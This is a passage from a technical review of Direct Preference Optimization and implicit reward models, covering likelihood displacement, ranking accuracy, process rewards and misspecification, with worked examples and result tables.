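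Token scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, August 2026) reported that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training overlapped by only 56% with those at the end. The scores were also noisier where the reference policy was uncertain about the next token. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of high scores for punctuation and line breaks reflect an early stage of training. However, scores at the end of a run are the final scores by definition, so growing agreement with them doesn't show that they are correct.

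Their method weights tokens by these scores and keeps updating the weights, using a small network that also takes the reference policy's uncertainty into account. For one version of Llama-3-8B, it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%. Weights frozen early in training reached only 41.2%. But on MT-Bench, which covers multi-turn conversation, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10, so the gain isn't a general improvement. (A different quantity, the weights learned by their method, had an early-to-late overlap of only 33.6%.)

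### Finding mistakes in mathematical solutions

Mathematics offers a stricter test because one can check where a solution goes wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers normally need labels for individual steps to train one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained on right and wrong final answers instead, then scored each step by its log-ratio. They prove that, for any reward in log-ratio form, the sum of log-ratios up to some point equals

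β log E[exp(r̂/β)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward of the finished response and the average runs over completions by the reference policy. This extends the Q-function reading beyond DPO to other losses. But r̂ is the model's own estimate. The formula holds even if that estimate is wrong, so it doesn't prove that a low-scoring step contains an error.

To test the scores, Yuan and colleagues generated up to 64 solutions per problem and kept the one whose worst step scored highest. Averaged over three generating models and several sample counts, the DPO version chose a correct solution 50.4% of the time. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which estimates step labels by generating many continuations, reached 47.8%. It needed about 39 times as much computation as their version that trains on unpaired answers, which are the easiest to label. A single solution was correct 39% of the time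 on average. Choosing by the untrained reference model's probabilities raised this to 45.8%, so much of the improvement required no reward training.

The DPO-trained scorer also became worse at solving problems itself, with its accuracy falling from 45.2% to 25.8%. In the ideal theory, the policy that encodes a reward is also the best policy for that reward, but in practice a model that is far from optimal can still produce useful scores. *AgentRM* (2025) applies the same method of deriving step rewards to agents, training on how far each attempt progressed toward completing its task.

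In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores locate mistakes, which choosing among finished solutions doesn't show. They used ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the faulty step. They argue that training on whole responses leaves token credit "weakly identified", as in the comparison of AA with BB. Their alternative keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every point in a solution to predict whether the final answer will be right. A step's credit is then the change in that prediction. The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench, where higher is better.

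| Model | DPO | Yuan and colleagues' method | Training at every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

On Qwen3-8B, the three methods scored 46.7, 46.7 and 46.8% at choosing among finished solutions, so that test does not show their difference in locating errors. That difference is much smaller for the 8B model than for the 0.6B model, which suggests that larger models may generalise better from whole responses. ProcessBench solutions also have a different format from the training data, so the DPO scores may be lower partly because the text is unfamiliar, and not only because credit is misplaced.

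A reward model that ranks whole responses more accurately can still train a worse policy. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) describes a token-level reward model that ranks pairs of responses less accurately than DPO's implicit reward but trains better policies.

### Why preferred responses become less probable

DPO often makes even the preferred response less probable, as it did in Agarwal and colleagues' summarisation runs. The loss still falls because the rejected response drops further. Rafailov and colleagues offered an explanation under the heading "Likelihoods should decrease when using DPO". If one averages the implicit reward over responses from the reference policy, then

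E[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy has moved, so the average implicit reward must fall.

The formula is correct, but it applies only to that average, and it holds for any change to the policy, good or bad. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses 50% each, and training moves the preferred one to 90% and the other to 10%. Their log-ratios are then 0.59 and −1.61, so the average falls from 0 to −0.51 even though the preferred response has become more probable.

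Applying the formula to preferred responses assumes that the reference policy generates them as often as they appear in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred responses before DPO, which brings these frequencies closer together. In their experiment, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell after such fine-tuning, while without it the rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. This gives the explanation some support in this common setting, but even there it concerns an average and doesn't show which responses lose probability or where that probability goes.

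Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred response's probability. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. They saw similar falls with IPO and in models that had no prior fine-tuning.

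Their explanation is based on the gradient. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying an internal vector, which represents the text so far, by the token's output vector. Training on a pair moves the internal vector along the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. For example, suppose each output vector is a single fixed number: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the internal number by (−1) − (−2) = 1. The logits then change by 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains most.

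For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the internal vectors of both responses. To simplify the mathematics, they treated those vectors as freely trainable. They then trained real models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The more similar the responses in the pairs were, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and for the least similar pairs it rose. This contradicts any general claim that DPO must make preferred responses less probable, but it doesn't contradict the formula for the average.

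The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO on pairs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses to train the model to refuse unsafe requests. In over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, so training often made one refusal less likely in favour of another, and probability shifted to compliant responses. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, after adjusting for length, prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss did.

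## From 2024 to 2026: what the implicit reward measures

DPO can make a preferred response less probable than it was before training. It can also leave that response less probable than the rejected one, even when the loss is low and the implicit reward ranks the two correctly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often the second problem occurs. Three later critiques examine how well the implicit reward generalises, and what happens when the policy can't express the true reward or when people's choices don't come from a reward at all.

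### Change from the reference policy, not probability

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. It differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which depends only on how much each response's probability has changed relative to the reference policy.

Let k be the log-odds by which the reference policy favors the rejected response, and let h, as before, be the change in log-odds toward the preferred one. The ranking is correct only once h reaches k. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the DPO loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βk). Suppose k = 50, β = 0.1, and training has raised h to 30. The implicit rewards now differ by 3 in the right direction, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. But the rejected response is still about 485 million (e^20) times as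 probable as the preferred one. The loss would have to fall below 0.007 for the ranking to be correct.

Chen and colleagues measured four public models with 7 billion parameters, two trained with DPO and two with RLHF, on the AlpacaFarm validation set. Ranking accuracy was only 40–42%. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their probability, but dividing each log-probability by response length raised accuracy only to 53–54%. They then estimated the accuracy that perfect training would achieve, using the formula for the optimal log-odds and the share of raters who chose each response. Across a range of β values, the median estimate was 93–99%, or 73–98% after adjusting for length.

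This gap mixes failure to learn the training pairs with failure to generalize to new ones. The ideal figures assume training on the test pairs, which these models may never have seen. A separate experiment avoids this problem by tracking pairs in the training data. When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

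Developers shouldn't necessarily train for higher ranking accuracy, because a policy can become better at ranking two given texts while becoming worse at writing its own. Early in one DPO run, ranking accuracy and win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

IPO has a stricter version of the same limit. Its loss on a single pair is zero at h = 1/(2β), so if k is larger than that, the ranking is still wrong when the loss reaches zero. At β = 0.1, this applies to every pair in which the reference policy makes the rejected response more than e^5 (about 150) times as probable as the preferred one. DPO would eventually correct such a pair if training continued on a single fixed label.

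*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* draws a stronger conclusion. Its main theorem states that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum makes every preferred response more probable than the rejected one. In the notation above, this means k must be smaller than the reward difference divided by β.

That condition isn't necessary. If the preferred response wins with probability p = σ(Δr), where Δr is the reward difference, the expected DPO loss on a pair is

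−p log σ(βh) − (1−p) log σ(−βh).

The DPO loss is lowest at h = Δr/β, which is the RLHF optimum for any value of k. In the earlier example with β = 1, people choose the better response 73% of the time, but the RLHF optimum gives it a probability of only 40%. The DPO loss is 0.582 at that optimum and increases to 0.596 if the probability of the better response is raised to 50%.

The proof in Appendix D.3 of the 2026 paper reaches the opposite result because it counts only labels that favor the preferred response. It moves the RLHF optimum slightly toward that response and shows that the loss falls. In the example, 27% of labels favor the other response, and including them makes the loss rise. This step of the proof also never uses the condition on the reference policy, so the same argument would imply that the methods differ even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of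 the theorem. If all labels favor one response, DPO has no finite optimum for any reference policy, which is the overfitting problem from 2023.

A narrower claim survives, which is that neither DPO nor RLHF guarantees that the final policy prefers what people prefer, and that a poor reference policy makes failure more likely. The 2026 paper estimates that the RLHF optimum would rank 45.5% of pairs wrongly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. But its average Δr/β is only 0.20, which implies a reward difference of 0.02 and a 50.5% preference for the chosen response. A 95% preference would give a Δr/β of about 30 and correct many more of the reference policy's wrong rankings. The 45.5% therefore mostly reflects how often the reference policy favored the rejected response.

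The paper's remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a margin from the difference in implicit rewards, so that training pushes harder toward the preferred response. When the researchers deliberately fine-tuned the reference policy on rejected responses, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24–28%, against 15–17% for DPO. This supports the concern about poor reference policies, but the comparison didn't include RLHF, so it doesn't show that RLHF would have done better. It is also unclear why CPO works. With the original reference policy, only preventing k from being positive gave a win rate of 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO. In addition, the margin as printed is proportional to the sum of 1/π_ref for the two responses, which is astronomically large for any long text. Taken literally, it would make training push on every pair with full force, however well the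 policy already ranked it.

### A reward model that depends on wording

A policy can be used only to score responses with its implicit reward, not to generate them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal vector for the finished response. Both kinds started from the same language models and were trained on the same preference pairs with the same logistic loss. Earlier studies had found that implicit rewards tend to rank new responses less accurately than explicit ones.

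Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts one proposed explanation, that such a model has a harder task because it must learn to do both. An implicit reward depends on a ratio of probabilities, so a correct answer can have a high reward while remaining very unlikely. With β = 0.1, the total probability of right answers needs to grow by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000, to separate them from wrong answers by a reward of 1. If it starts at 10^−12, it needs to reach no more than about 2 × 10^−8.

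They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit model, based on Pythia-1B, distinguished valid from invalid routes with a test accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the explicit model. Yet the implicit model couldn't generate a single valid route, even for networks in its training data.

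Their own explanation is that learning spreads from one response to another differently in the two kinds of model. Training that raises an explicit model's score for "Yes" also tends to raise its score for "Sure" if the two have similar internal vectors. In an implicit model, "Yes" and "Sure" compete for probability as the next token, so raising one can lower the other. The mathematical analysis holds the internal vectors fixed and trains only the final layer. If responses are also one token long, each update changes the logits of only the two tokens in the pair. Tokens that never appeared in training keep their logits, so their implicit rewards all stay equal, and the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of such tokens is exactly 50%.

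Razin and colleagues found an even worse result for implicit reward models in a small experiment with fully trained models. They trained four language models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, using four hand-written versions of each. Both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked these versions perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had reversed the preference, as one would expect if similar phrasings compete.

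Larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat responses, or on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
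| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The UltraFeedback results support the explanation less clearly than the small experiment. Rewording lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the implicit models were less accurate on reworded text mainly because they were already less accurate before the rewording. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test responses already differ from the training responses in wording. The RewardMATH results are more striking because only the implicit models collapsed on the second set of mathematics problems, though those problems may differ in more than wording. Nobody has explained why implicit rewards did better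 when the test moved from chat to mathematics and code. Further tests ruled out two other causes of the gap, the reference policy in the formula and the use of internal vectors from the middle of a response.

### The nearest reward that the policy can express

The experiments above concern how a network generalises from limited data, but even with unlimited data and perfect training, DPO can produce a worse policy than RLHF if the model isn't flexible enough. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) explains why, and shows that the result can be even worse than the starting policy.

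A policy with d adjustable parameters can express only a d-dimensional set of implicit rewards, while the true reward has a separate value for every possible response to every prompt. If the true reward lies outside the set, DPO picks the member that minimizes the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs people compared.

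Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 2. Raising θ makes a₁ more likely and a₂ less likely.

Up to a constant, the implicit rewards of a₁, a₂ and a₃ are βθ, −βθ and 0. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between a₁ and a₃. The true rewards of these two differ by 1, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. That fits the common comparisons but gives a₂, the best response, the lowest implicit reward. Here are the results at β = 1.

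| Method | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between a₁ and a₃ | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction once comparisons of a₁ and a₃ make up more than about 65% of the data, assuming the other two pairs are equally common. RLHF avoids this because its second stage maximises expected reward directly. With an accurate reward model and perfect optimisation, RLHF can't end up with a lower expected reward than the starting policy, because it can always leave that policy unchanged.

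Gopalan and colleagues derive their general results for large β, where the policy stays so close to the reference that the set of implicit rewards is approximately flat. In practice, β is often 0.1 or less, and policies move much further from the reference. The three-response failure doesn't depend on this approximation, because differences in implicit reward are exactly proportional to θ in that example. How much the problem affects real language models is less certain, since they usually have enough parameters to fit the training data.

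The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty keeps these numbers from changing the direction in which RLHF would move the policy, at least for small steps. In the example, near θ = 0, adding the same amount to the rewards of a₁ and a₂ does not change that direction, because raising one probability lowers the other equally. The true rewards 2, 3 and 1 then split into an implicit reward of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and a remainder of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The added numbers account for the remainder, so the policy moves toward a₂ regardless of the mix of comparisons. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives a₂ a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.66 for RLHF, and the two agree only as β becomes large.

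Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 39.3% with AuxDPO, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. When the training data also came from MMLU-Pro, the scores were 52.0%, 47.2% and 46.6%, respectively. These gains are substantial, but they don't confirm the geometric explanation, because the extra numbers could also absorb noisy labels and the language-model experiments did not include RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to approximate.

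### A score for preferences that may not have one

Gopalan and colleagues assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and study what happens when the policy can't represent the underlying reward. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study the opposite case, where the policy can be arbitrarily flexible but no reward fits the choices.

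Suppose people prefer a to b 80% of the time, b to c 80% of the time, and a to c 90% of the time. These preferences rank the three consistently, but they don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model the odds multiply, so odds of 4 to 1 for each of the first two preferences imply odds of 16 to 1 for a over c. People would then prefer a to c about 94% of the time, but 90% is odds of only 9 to 1.

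Wills and colleagues measure the discrepancy by adding the log-odds around the triangle, from a to b, b to c and c back to a. Here the sum is 1.39 + 1.39 − 2.20 = 0.58. If the log-odds were differences between scores, the sum would be zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. Triangle-curl is the average of the squared sum over randomly drawn sets of three responses. It is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

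They prove an upper bound on the gap between DPO's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. One part of the bound shrinks as the network grows. The other is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which doesn't depend on the network. If the scores are bounded and the preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap also has a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so more capacity can't remove the error.

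The error may still be small. If all three pairs above are equally common, the best DPO can do is predict preferences of about 78%, 78% and 92%. It gets the order right and misses each probability by about 2 percentage points. The error is much larger for a cycle, because DPO gives all three responses the same implicit reward and so predicts 50% for every pair, even if each preference in the cycle is 80%. Triangle-curl is also larger for the cycle, but a positive value alone isn't enough to tell whether DPO will get the order wrong.

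Wills and colleagues also bound how often the implicit reward picks the response people prefer. When the loss is close to its minimum, this accuracy must be close to its maximum. Citing Chen and colleagues, they note that this accuracy measures changes relative to the reference policy. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the preferred response is the more probable one or that the model writes better responses.

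Their analysis assumes finite log-odds, so it excludes deterministic preferences, the central case in the 2023 overfitting argument. Their result for finite datasets allows a single label per pair but limits scores to a fixed range, a safeguard that ordinary DPO lacks. They don't measure triangle-curl in any real dataset and leave a practical way of estimating it to future work.
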